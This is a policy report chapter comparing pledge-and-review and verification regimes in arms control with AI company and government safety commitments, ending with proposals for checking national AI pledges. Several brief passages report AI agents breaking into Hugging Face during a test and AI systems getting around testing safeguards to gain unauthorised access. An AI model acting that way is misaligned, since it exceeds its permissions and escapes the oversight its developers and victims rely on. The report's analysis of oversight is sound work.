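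Many governments do not submit declarations. According to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling* (2025), the most reports submitted in one year was 113, from about 60 per cent of the 189 parties. By mid-September 2025, nearly five months after that year's deadline, 108 had arrived. The public cannot read all of them, because the Unit's *CBM statistics* page links to a report only if the government that wrote it agrees. *BWC confidence-building measures*, by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, lists restricted access to many reports among the system's weaknesses, along with low participation, doubts about accuracy and a lack of analysis.

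The Biological Weapons Convention's support unit has four staff, who collect governments' reports and help to run meetings but have no mandate to judge whether a report is true. A government that suspects another can ask for consultations or take the matter to the UN Security Council. Russia did both in 2022, when it accused the United States of running military biological programmes in Ukraine. The United States denied it, the consultations did not resolve the dispute, and the Council voted down a Russian proposal for an investigation. No neutral inspectors had ever examined the laboratories for the convention, so governments mostly believed whichever side they had trusted before.

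Declarations without checks are also easy to falsify. The Soviet Union began filing them in 1987 while running a vast secret biological weapons programme. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a study of security agreements that looks for lessons about AI, recounts how defectors exposed the programme. A cheating government could file a reassuring report as easily as an honest government could, so the report alone should not raise a rival's confidence above the threshold for cooperation in Kydd's model.

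Governments negotiated for years over a system of inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly because inspectors might expose drug companies' proprietary information. It also doubted that inspections would catch a determined cheat, since the same equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon and a laboratory can destroy the evidence quickly. Inspections thorough enough to catch such a cheat would put more proprietary information at risk.

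The reports still give intelligence agencies a specific claim to test, and a government that leaves out a laboratory has more to explain if someone finds it. Preparing a report can also help a government apply the convention at home, according to CBW Events (2025), a service that covers the convention's meetings. The convention's members disagree about whether to add more voluntary measures. Some consider them a distraction from proper verification, while others want to use them to try out ideas for verification. In August 2025 the members were discussing a draft that included possible legally binding measures, CBW Events reported.

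### The Nuclear Security Summits

Pledge and review seems to have worked better in efforts to keep nuclear material away from terrorists. President Barack Obama hosted leaders from 46 other countries in Washington in April 2010, and summits followed in Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington in 2016. Leaders announced what their countries would do, and their governments reported progress at the next summit. Ukraine, for example, promised in 2010 to give up all its highly enriched uranium, which terrorists could use in a bomb. The last shipment left for Russia in March 2012, days before the Seoul summit.

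In 2012 two American organisations, the Arms Control Association and the Partnership for Global Security, judged that governments had completed about 80 per cent of the more than 60 national commitments they made in Washington. The White House calculated in 2016 that countries had carried out nearly three-quarters of the more than 260 commitments they made at the first three summits. That figure includes pledges only two years old. Both counts depended heavily on governments' own statements, and the White House was assessing its own president's initiative.

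These completion rates have the same weakness as the compliance figures for climate targets, because each government chose its own pledge. The pledges ranged from giving up bomb material to hosting a training course. The United States had also been helping countries remove highly enriched uranium for years before the first summit, so some of the shipments would have happened anyway. The summits probably sped up some shipments, since few leaders would want to meet the American president again without having kept a simple promise.

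Removing uranium is unusually well suited to public pledges. The country that receives the material can measure it, so others don't have to rely only on the sender's word. Governments usually kept a shipment secret until it had arrived, so the announcement could not help anyone steal it on the way. A promise to guard a storage site better is much harder to review in public, because proof would reveal details of the guards, locks and alarms. The summits also dealt mainly with civilian material, although more than 80 per cent of the world's weapons-usable material was in military programmes. Russia, which has one of the largest stocks, did not attend in 2016, and there has been no summit since.

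### What New START kept private

New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total. Satellites can count missile silos and submarines, but they can't see how many warheads are inside a missile. The two governments therefore exchanged detailed data twice a year and notified each other whenever a missile or launcher changed status. Each could carry out 18 inspections a year, according to Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?*

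Article VII of New START, the treaty between the United States and Russia, specified what information the public could see.

| Information | Who could see it |
|---|---|
| Each side's totals under the three limits | Anyone, if either government published them |
| Other data about a country's own forces | The other side, and the public if that country chose |
| Other data about the other side's forces | The two governments, unless both agreed to publish |
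| Coordinates, site diagrams and the identification numbers of weapons | The two governments, unless both agreed to publish |

Inspections gave both sides a reason to declare honest figures. At the start of a visit to a missile or submarine base, the hosts declared how many warheads each deployed missile there carried. The inspectors then picked one missile and counted its warheads, which the hosts could cover to hide their design. If one missile in ten carried an extra warhead, a single random check would probably miss those missiles, but ten checks, the most the treaty allowed in a year, would have about a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one.

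The United States and Russia agreed to stop New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. Russia refused to let them restart in 2022, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin complained that the West was helping Ukraine strike Russian bomber bases while asking to inspect Russian nuclear sites. Whether or not this was his real reason, it is the fear that Coe and Vaynman describe. Russia suspended its participation that month and stopped sending data and notifications, though it promised to respect the limits.

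The United States stopped sending its own data in response. In May 2023 it still published its totals of 1,419 warheads on 662 deployed missiles and bombers, citing "the interest of transparency", as Defense Daily reported. Russia could read these totals online but no longer received the base-by-base figures it needed to check them.

In its last declaration, for September 2022, Russia reported 1,549 warheads, one below the limit, so even a small increase would have broken the treaty. In its *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), the U.S. State Department could not confirm that Russia had stayed within the limit throughout 2024. The department was highly confident that Russia had not exceeded the limit by much, but thought it might have slightly exceeded it for part of the year. It acknowledged that data and inspections would not have removed all uncertainty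 about the exact number.

The limits seem to have held, at least roughly, for almost two years without data and more than four without inspections. Satellites could still have revealed a large build-up, and neither side had much to gain from a small one. Knowledge from the earlier inspections also remained useful for a while, but became less so as each side moved and replaced its missiles.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to observe the treaty's limits for another year without verification, and Donald Trump called this a good idea, but the United States never formally replied, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026). Russia's foreign minister said a few days later that his country would respect the limits as long as the United States did, but the two countries have no agreed way to check compliance.

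The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* warns that planners without good data will prepare for the worst. The United States and Russia both have missiles that can carry more warheads than they do now. If both countries used all their spare capacity, their arsenals could nearly double, though the researchers consider that highly unlikely. They suggest that a future agreement could use satellites instead of inspections to check the number of launchers and bombers, but satellites would not show how many warheads each missile carried.

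In November 2026, the leaders of the United States, China and Russia pledged to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no talks on limiting weapons, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply.

### Is confidential exchange better?

New START is a good argument for confidentiality. Each government gave its main rival details it would not have made public, and received details it could check in return. If the treaty had required both to publish everything, they would probably have agreed to share much less. Publishing the coordinates and site diagrams would have told the two parties nothing extra, and terrorists and other governments could have used them.

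Private talks can also make it easier to correct mistakes, because officials can admit an error without giving opponents at home a scandal to exploit. Under the first START treaty, a joint commission met in confidence to discuss suspected violations, and Wasil and colleagues report that the two sides resolved their disputes through the commission and other diplomatic channels. Publicity can do harm even when the accusation is true, a problem that Carnegie and Carson, whose research Coe and Vaynman summarise, call the "disclosure dilemma". A government that reveals another's cheating may make other countries less willing to comply, because they learn that cheating happens. It may also reveal how it found out, and so lose the ability to catch the next violation.

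The main objection to confidentiality is that other countries have to trust the governments involved, which may have their own reasons to keep quiet. When Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Soviet weapons scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the biological programme, the British and American governments kept his account secret. They raised it privately with Gorbachev, whom they did not want to weaken. Their pressure led to visits to some of the laboratories in 1991, but Soviet officials continued to deny that the programme existed, and parts of it were still running after the visits. Other members of the convention, who had given up biological weapons themselves, did not know that one of its founders was violating it. Publicity might have ended the programme sooner, though it might also have put a stop to the visits.

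New START partly met this objection by combining the two kinds of disclosure. The totals were public, so other countries and independent researchers could follow the reductions. The State Department also published a yearly judgment on Russian compliance and put the sensitive evidence in a classified annex. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New START Has Expired. Congress's Oversight Tools Shouldn't*, the executive branch also had to brief the Senate before and after each meeting of the treaty's commission. American legislators could therefore question the government about information the public never saw. These duties applied only while the treaty was in force.

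The kind of disclosure that builds trust depends on who has to act on it and what they can check. A public announcement can be enough when the evidence is hard to fake and no longer sensitive, as with uranium that another country has already received. Voters and campaigners can use only public disclosures. A rival's armed forces need details that no government would publish when they decide whether to hold back, and a confidential exchange can supply them. But the biological declarations show that restricting who can read a report does not make it more believable. If cheating would bring a large advantage and satellites cannot detect it, the other side also needs inspectors, or a device such as the factory sensor that checks one thing and reveals little else.

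## What has been pledged on AI, and who has checked

Most published pledges on AI so far come from companies. Only a few firms build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), and since 2023 governments have mostly asked those firms for promises instead of making their own. Four sets of these pledges require the companies to make something public.

| Pledge | Who takes part | What they must publish | Deadline | Who reviews it |
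|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | 16 companies | Reports on the abilities, limits and safety tests of new models | At each major release | Nobody |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 20 companies | A framework for handling severe risks | February 2025 | Nobody |
| Hiroshima Process reports, 2025 | 20 organisations in the first round | Answers to a standard questionnaire | April 2025, then every year | The OECD publishes the answers but does not verify them |
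| White House accord, 2026 | 6 companies | A plan and timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 | An auditor hired by the company, and a committee of its own board |

### What the companies promised

The Biden administration obtained the first set of commitments from seven companies in July 2023, from eight more that September and from Apple in July 2024. The companies promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks and protect their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to report publicly on what they had done.

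The second set of pledges dates from an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at first and four joined later. The signatories include firms from China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define in it the thresholds above which a model's risks would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company sets its own thresholds, much as each government writes its own NDC.

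In 2023 the G7 countries also adopted a code of conduct for AI developers through the Hiroshima Process. The OECD opened a reporting framework for it in February 2025. Developers fill in a questionnaire with seven sections, covering topics such as how they identify risks, secure their models and handle incidents. The framework is the closest equivalent in AI to the Paris transparency reports, because participating developers all answer the same questions and update their answers every year. But participation is voluntary, no expert team asks follow-up questions, and no government can press a company in public about a vague answer.

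President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed the newest set of AI commitments on 29 September 2026. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and it is also known as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Amazon and Microsoft, which both made the 2023 commitments, did not sign.

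*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and an internal team checks that this monitoring works. An external auditor makes its own assessment, and an independent board committee receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. None of the four layers includes publishing the auditor's findings.

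The accord originally had no dates. In early December the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards in place and will aim to hold a board committee meeting. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. In January anyone will be able to check whether the six companies have announced their plans, but not whether their controls work.

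The administration has not announced any way of enforcing the accord either. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The task force that negotiated the dates sounded stricter in October, when it started work and told companies to report incidents. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as quoted in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

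The US Commerce Department has a centre that tests AI models and could in principle check what the companies report. However, according to *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by PBS News, officials at the centre were informally reporting to a White House office, although the centre is supposed to be independent. Officials who answered to the people who arranged the accord would find it harder to announce that it had failed.

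### How well companies kept the 2023 commitments

The reported average of about 53 per cent for the White House commitments comes from Wang, Huang and colleagues' *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the White House's own wording. A company got a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

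OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 per cent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The results also varied by subject:

| Commitment or indicator | Result |
|---|---|
| Reporting what models can do | All 16 companies |
| Labelling AI-generated images and audio | 92% on average |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% on average |
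| Protecting model weights | 17% on average, with 11 companies at zero |
| Sharing information with the government | Two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Helping citizens to understand AI | No company |

The paper gives a second average for protecting model weights, 22.9 per cent, which cannot be right. Five companies scored above zero. The best three got two of the three points each, and the other two got at most one each, so the total is at most 8 of a possible 48 points, or 17 per cent.

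A larger weakness of the scores is that they measure what companies disclosed, and most of the commitments did not require disclosure. A company that protects its model weights well but says nothing about it scores zero, the same as a company that leaves them unprotected. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and add that publishing every detail of the protection could help a thief. Arms control declarations can also reveal too much.

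Eight of the 16 companies do not make models that produce images or audio, so they automatically met the four indicators on labelling such content. Those indicators are worth 13 percentage points, more than a third of the total for a company that scored 37 per cent. Because every indicator counts equally, labelling affects the final score more than protecting model weights, which has only three indicators.

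Vague commitments, such as the companies' promise to protect children, were hard to score. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company was also doing something that contradicted it. Meta got the point for working with child protection groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The score also measures compliance, not effect. All 16 companies described what their models could do, but they have to do that to sell them. The seven original signatories averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that joined two months later averaged 45 per cent. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's business better from the start. Downs and colleagues would have expected this, because companies, like governments, prefer promises that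 require little change. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report within six months on how they have kept each promise, partly to show whether they changed anything.

Published documents can also look good when practice is poor. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Duball relays a New York Times report, based on internal emails, that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months earlier. OpenAI had the highest score of all, but a scorecard based on published company documents would have missed those emails.

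### The Seoul deadline

The Seoul commitments were easier to check because the companies had promised to publish a safety framework by a set date. About a month after the deadline, METR, an American organisation that tests frontier models, found that 12 companies had published one (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). That left eight of the 20 signatories without one. Even so, the companies did better than governments, most of which missed a deadline for new NDCs that fell in the same month as the companies' deadline. But the companies were a small group of volunteers, and most of those with frameworks were large firms that already had safety staff.

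One of the 12 frameworks was only a draft. xAI published it on the eve of the Paris summit and promised a final version within three months. The Midas Project, an American watchdog group, pointed out in May 2025 that the date had passed. xAI published the final version in August. Outsiders can catch a missed deadline with little effort, but it is hard to tell whether their attention made xAI publish the final version sooner.

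The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that wants stricter limits on AI, publishes the AI Safety Index, in which an expert panel grades companies' safety practices. The latest edition came out in summer 2026. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade, a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five companies got a D or D minus. None of the eight got higher than a D for existential safety, which includes having a credible plan to keep control of AI that is more capable than people.

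OpenAI scored 83 per cent in one assessment and a C+ in the other. The two cover different years and measure different things. Wang and colleagues gave credit for sufficient evidence that a company had taken a promised step, while the institute's panel judged whether the company was doing enough. The Paris rules also distinguish progress from adequacy, but campaign groups are still free to judge adequacy.

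### When a company revises its pledge

Anthropic's 2023 safety policy was among the most demanding in the industry. The company promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures did not keep up with the models' capabilities. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Its new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the company promises to publish regular reports on the risks of its models.

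Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace of development. Conditional cooperators in the laboratory games behaved similarly, cooperating less when others did. If Anthropic was right about its rivals, keeping the pledge might have hurt the company badly without making anyone safer.

Other developers learn less from a pledge if the company that made it can drop it when it becomes hard to keep. A promise to pause is easy to keep until models are dangerous enough to trigger it, so the years in which Anthropic kept its promise are weak evidence that it would ever have paused.

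The strongest public criticism came nine months later, on 18 November 2026, when the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released a statement that Anthropic was "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the organisers cited the dropped commitments, and the statement accused Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning others against it. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and some people who want AI to develop faster. The centre counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

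Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, so it had more reason than usual to care about its reputation. It is too early to tell if the statement will change its policy. But critics could make this complaint only because Anthropic had published a promise to pause and then, openly, a weaker one. Companies that never promised to pause can't be accused of breaking that promise. A high pledge also counted against players in the final grading of the Magdeburg experiment. If shaming falls mostly on those who promised most, other companies may decide to promise little.

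Anthropic had also signed the Seoul commitments, and so promised not to develop a model if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds. People can argue about whether the new policy is consistent with that promise, but the signatories never set up a body that could decide.

### Laws that require publication

Some American states now legally require part of what companies had volunteered to do. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. Each company still writes its own framework, but the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if the company does not follow it. Bodansky's distinction between who sets a commitment and whether it is binding also applies here. A company may weaken its framework, but must publish the new version and its reasons within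 30 days.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time. From 2028 it will also require annual independent audits, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes as a first for a state law.

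The laws require companies to publish information, whereas the easiest way to avoid the Hiroshima questionnaire was not to take part. They also give an official a reason to read what companies publish. But the laws bind companies, so other governments cannot learn from them what the United States will do. Members of Congress have tried several times to override state AI laws, so the duty to publish may not last.

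The European Union's 2025 code of practice goes further by having the companies that sign it send their safety frameworks and model reports to the European Commission's AI Office. The office can read details that the public cannot, much as the US and Russian governments could under New START. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and others have signed the code, but Meta refused.

### What governments have signed

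No leading AI power seems to have published an AI equivalent of a nationally determined contribution (NDC) under the Paris Agreement, with a dated commitment about its own frontier development that others then review. The agreements governments have signed together are mostly statements of principle. The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 has the most important signatories. In it, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, but they set themselves no targets.

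In September 2026, shortly before the UN Security Council met to discuss AI, a group led by Norway and Finland issued a stronger statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The signatories include leaders or ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. They cited recent cases of AI systems that got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems.

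The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before they release a model, and they want independent evaluators to have enough access to assess the risks. They also want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore creating an international institution for AI. These are mainly requests to others. No signatory promised to pass a testing law by a set date, so a reviewer would have nothing to check its later conduct against.

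The group also lacked the countries whose conduct matters most. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. In *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026), the Future of Life Institute's policy director responded to the call by urging a different emphasis, on immediate limits to recursive self-improvement (using AI to build better AI).

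The declaration that President Emmanuel Macron brokered in Paris on 9 November 2026 is closer to pledge and review. The French presidency (Élysée) published it in *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Governments and companies signed it, and it includes a promise about publication that someone could check. According to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories agree to "publish the non-sensitive findings of our evaluations in a standardized format". They will also create a public repository, which could hold test methods, risk assessments and stress test results.

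A standard format would make the findings easier to compare than NDCs are. If two companies used the same method to test whether their models could help someone make biological weapons, outsiders could compare the results. But the declaration does not specify the format, set a date for agreeing on it, or name anyone to check that the findings are complete. It also does not define "non-sensitive", so a company or government could call a result it dislikes sensitive, and outsiders could not easily tell whether the reason was security or embarrassment.

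In Paris, developers also promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks, and to build in ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. They agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them plenty of room to refuse. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French safety group, thinks the declaration is too weak.

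| | Countries |
|---|---|
| Signed both | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Netherlands, Norway |
| Call for Control only | Australia, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Turkey, United Arab Emirates |
| Paris Declaration only | France, Japan, Sierra Leone, United Kingdom |
| Neither | China, India, United States |

The table uses the Finnish president's list of 21 September for the call, which remained open to other leaders, and the Dutch government's list for the declaration. The second list is also uncertain, so anyone who wants to review the declaration will first have to establish who signed it. The Dutch government named nine countries, but on the same day Stanciuc counted six, without Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The Dutch list has nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging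 Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Stanciuc adds a tenth, Sakana AI.

Google and Meta did not sign in Paris, and Nvidia and xAI are on neither list. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, but his government did not sign. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House accord, which contains no promise to publish test results. Anthropic and OpenAI signed in both Paris and Washington. Rivals can therefore learn more about Anthropic and OpenAI than about the four companies that signed only in Washington, which gives those four an advantage if the findings are commercially useful.

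### A promise without a text

The two countries with the most advanced AI have mostly dealt with each other directly. In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping then discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account was that AI should stay "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

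Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reported that this agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether it covers all weapons or only some, or whether a human must approve each strike or merely supervise the system. Without a text, neither government can show that the other has broken its word, and a reviewer has no terms to check compliance against.

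The same two countries put a narrower promise in writing in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi met in Lima. Both governments' accounts of the meeting included the need for humans, not AI, to control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Other governments can quote that promise back to them but can't check whether they are keeping it, because neither country will let outsiders inspect its nuclear command systems. The unwritten understanding of 2026 may still be useful if military officers on both sides know what it means and act on it, though other countries would have to take their word for that.

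## How national AI commitments could be reviewed

Several proposals for AI agreements would give reviewers more evidence to examine than the unwritten promise from Shenzhen. The proposals differ in who would see the evidence, from a few inspectors to the whole world, and in what would happen to a country that broke its commitments.

### The proposals

Ana Palacio, a former Spanish foreign minister, argues for copying the Paris climate system in Pearls and Irritations' *AI needs its own Paris Agreement* (2026). Countries would make commitments and strengthen them over time, and technical bodies would regularly review them. Palacio doubts that this is enough where trust is weak, so she adds ideas from nuclear control, including mandatory incident reports, independent tests of dangerous systems, and political bodies that could impose consequences. Governments kept penalties out of the Paris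 Agreement, and she doesn't explain why they would accept them for AI. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* is more sceptical of the model. It warns of weak targets, free riding, and governments that avoid criticising others for fear of drawing attention to their own failures.

Var Shankar of the Responsible AI Institute, a non-profit, prefers the money-laundering reviews as a model. In *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model for the G7*, Shankar points out that the FATF also began as a G7 project and now includes China, which the Hiroshima Process does not. The difficulty is finding an equivalent of the banks, which avoid countries that the FATF lists. Shankar suggests that governments might limit risky countries' access to advanced AI or cloud computing, but says the G7 would first have to agree much more closely on AI policy. Such limits would hurt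 countries that rent their AI from abroad but hardly affect the United States. Unlike a bank, a cloud company would lose customers and gain nothing by avoiding risky countries, so its government would probably have to force it to do so.

Plan A, a proposal by the American research group AI Futures Project, relies most on openness. It would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Under "total research transparency", companies would publish nearly everything about how they train models and what they do on their research computers, while protecting customers' conversations and the model weights. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that each country would regulate its own companies while the others watched. A government could ask the others to ban anything it saw and disliked.

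Under Plan A, the United States and China would verify how data centres were being used, in addition to relying on publicity. The equipment for this would cost several billion dollars at first. If the deal collapsed, the data centres built since it began would have to be destroyed, so that nobody could use the extra compute to race ahead. Kokotajlo and his co-authors give the plan, or something like it, a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening.

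Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a more gradual route. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wants AI companies to develop new capabilities more slowly, so that safety work and outside evaluators can keep up. His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

- Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic has committed to this alone.
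- Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The public would learn much less than under Plan A, because it would rely on what the evaluators were free to report. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

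Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, want to stop the race altogether. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times that many. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip), or the equivalent, outside monitored sites. Governments would also ban some AI research, since better methods would let people build dangerous models with less compute.

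MIRI's draft agreement makes almost no use of publicity. The United States and China would instead check compliance through inspectors, chip tracking, whistleblowers and their own intelligence agencies. Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement would give up some benefits of AI and the American lead in it, and would risk leaking secrets. They also say the political will for it does not yet exist.

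| Proposal | Who would see the evidence | What could follow a breach |
|---|---|---|
| AI Paris Agreement | Technical review bodies | Consequences that political bodies choose |
| FATF model | Evaluators from other countries | Less access to AI or cloud computing |
| Plan A | Everyone, for most research | A negotiated ban, or the end of the deal and destruction of new data centres |
| Embedded evaluators | Evaluators inside each company | A report by the evaluators |
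| MIRI's draft | Inspectors and intelligence agencies | Sanctions, or action to disrupt the project |

### What a country could pledge

Whichever model governments chose, they would need pledges that someone could check. A rough order, from the easiest to the hardest for outsiders, would be:

| Pledge | What outsiders could check | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Test models before release | Published results, by repeating the tests on the released model | Models that a company uses only internally |
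| Limit training compute | The number of chips at large sites, roughly | The size of each training run |
| Report serious incidents | Incidents that victims or whistleblowers reveal | Incidents that stay inside a company |
| Limit the share of compute for research | Spending figures that companies disclose | What the chips are actually doing |
| Limit AI that improves itself | Companies' public statements | Almost everything else |

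Outsiders can check some national AI commitments by testing released models themselves. If a government promised that no company would release a model that helps people make biological weapons, a foreign laboratory could repeat the tests done on a released model and publish a different result. The laboratory could not test a more capable model that a company had kept for its own staff.

Compute is attractive because it is physical and measurable. The United Nations briefing *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount of compute, its location and its division between training and running models as verifiable now or soon. Checking some of this would require access to the machines. Satellites may reveal a new data centre, but 200,000 H100s running at half speed could perform 10²⁴ calculations in under an hour and a half. Outsiders could therefore check a ceiling on a country's total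 chips far more easily than MIRI's ceiling on each training run.

A country that reports few AI incidents may be safe or secretive, and reviewers can't tell which from the reports. The attack on Hugging Face had a victim outside OpenAI, but when an AI system misbehaves on its developer's own computers, nobody outside the developer may know. A government that collected reports diligently could also look worse than one that didn't, so reviewers should not treat a high number of reports as a failure.

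The last pledge, to limit AI self-improvement, is the hardest to define and for outsiders to check. AI already helps to build the next generation of AI, so a limit would have to distinguish a useful programming assistant from a system that is improving itself too quickly. MIRI's draft relies partly on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce its research bans. The pledge is also among the most important, since Amodei names self-improvement as one of his two main reasons for wanting a slowdown.

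### An illustration: a country with a million chips

Suppose a country has 1,000,000 AI chips, all H100s, and pledges to use at most 20 per cent of them for research, including training new models. The other 800,000 serve customers. Kokotajlo has suggested making this 80–20 split a legal requirement. That would be demanding, since OpenAI devoted about half of its compute spending to research and development in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

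To estimate a country's computing power, reviewers could start with satellite images, power data, company accounts and chip sales. By Epoch's figures, an Nvidia H100 chip and its supporting equipment need about 1,450 watts, so a million would need about 1.45 gigawatts. But the same power could run about 690,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips, which would match the computing power of 1.75 million H100s. Reviewers would therefore need delivery records to find out which chips the country had.

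Even good public data would leave a wide margin of error. Epoch estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent chance that the true figure was between 1.25 and 2.19 million. With the same proportional margin, the range for the imaginary country would be about 720,000 to 1.26 million chips. That range spans about 540,000 chips, which is more than the country's whole research allowance of 200,000.

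Reviewers could learn even less from public data about how the chips were used, since the same chip can train a model in the morning and answer customers' questions in the afternoon. Epoch faced a similar problem when it estimated how much of Google's computing power went to its AI laboratory, DeepMind. Its estimate ranged from 32 to 67 per cent and involved "significant guesswork". If reviewers' estimate of the research share had the same proportional uncertainty, an estimate of 20 per cent would mean that the true share could be anywhere from 14 to 29 per cent.

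Access to the machines would help inspectors a great deal. Suppose the country secretly moved 100,000 customer chips to research, raising the true share to 30 per cent. If inspectors could pick chips at random, without warning, and see what each was doing, 20 checks would give them a 93 per cent chance of finding at least one of the moved chips. If the country had moved only 10,000 chips, they would need more than 180 checks for a 90 per cent chance. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips could eventually replace some visits, but Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuing physical access at first.

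Inspectors could still be misled about what chips are being used for. A chip running a finished model may be processing a paying customer's request or helping the company's engineers design the next model. To tell the difference, inspectors would have to know who sent the request and perhaps read it, which would intrude on customers' privacy.

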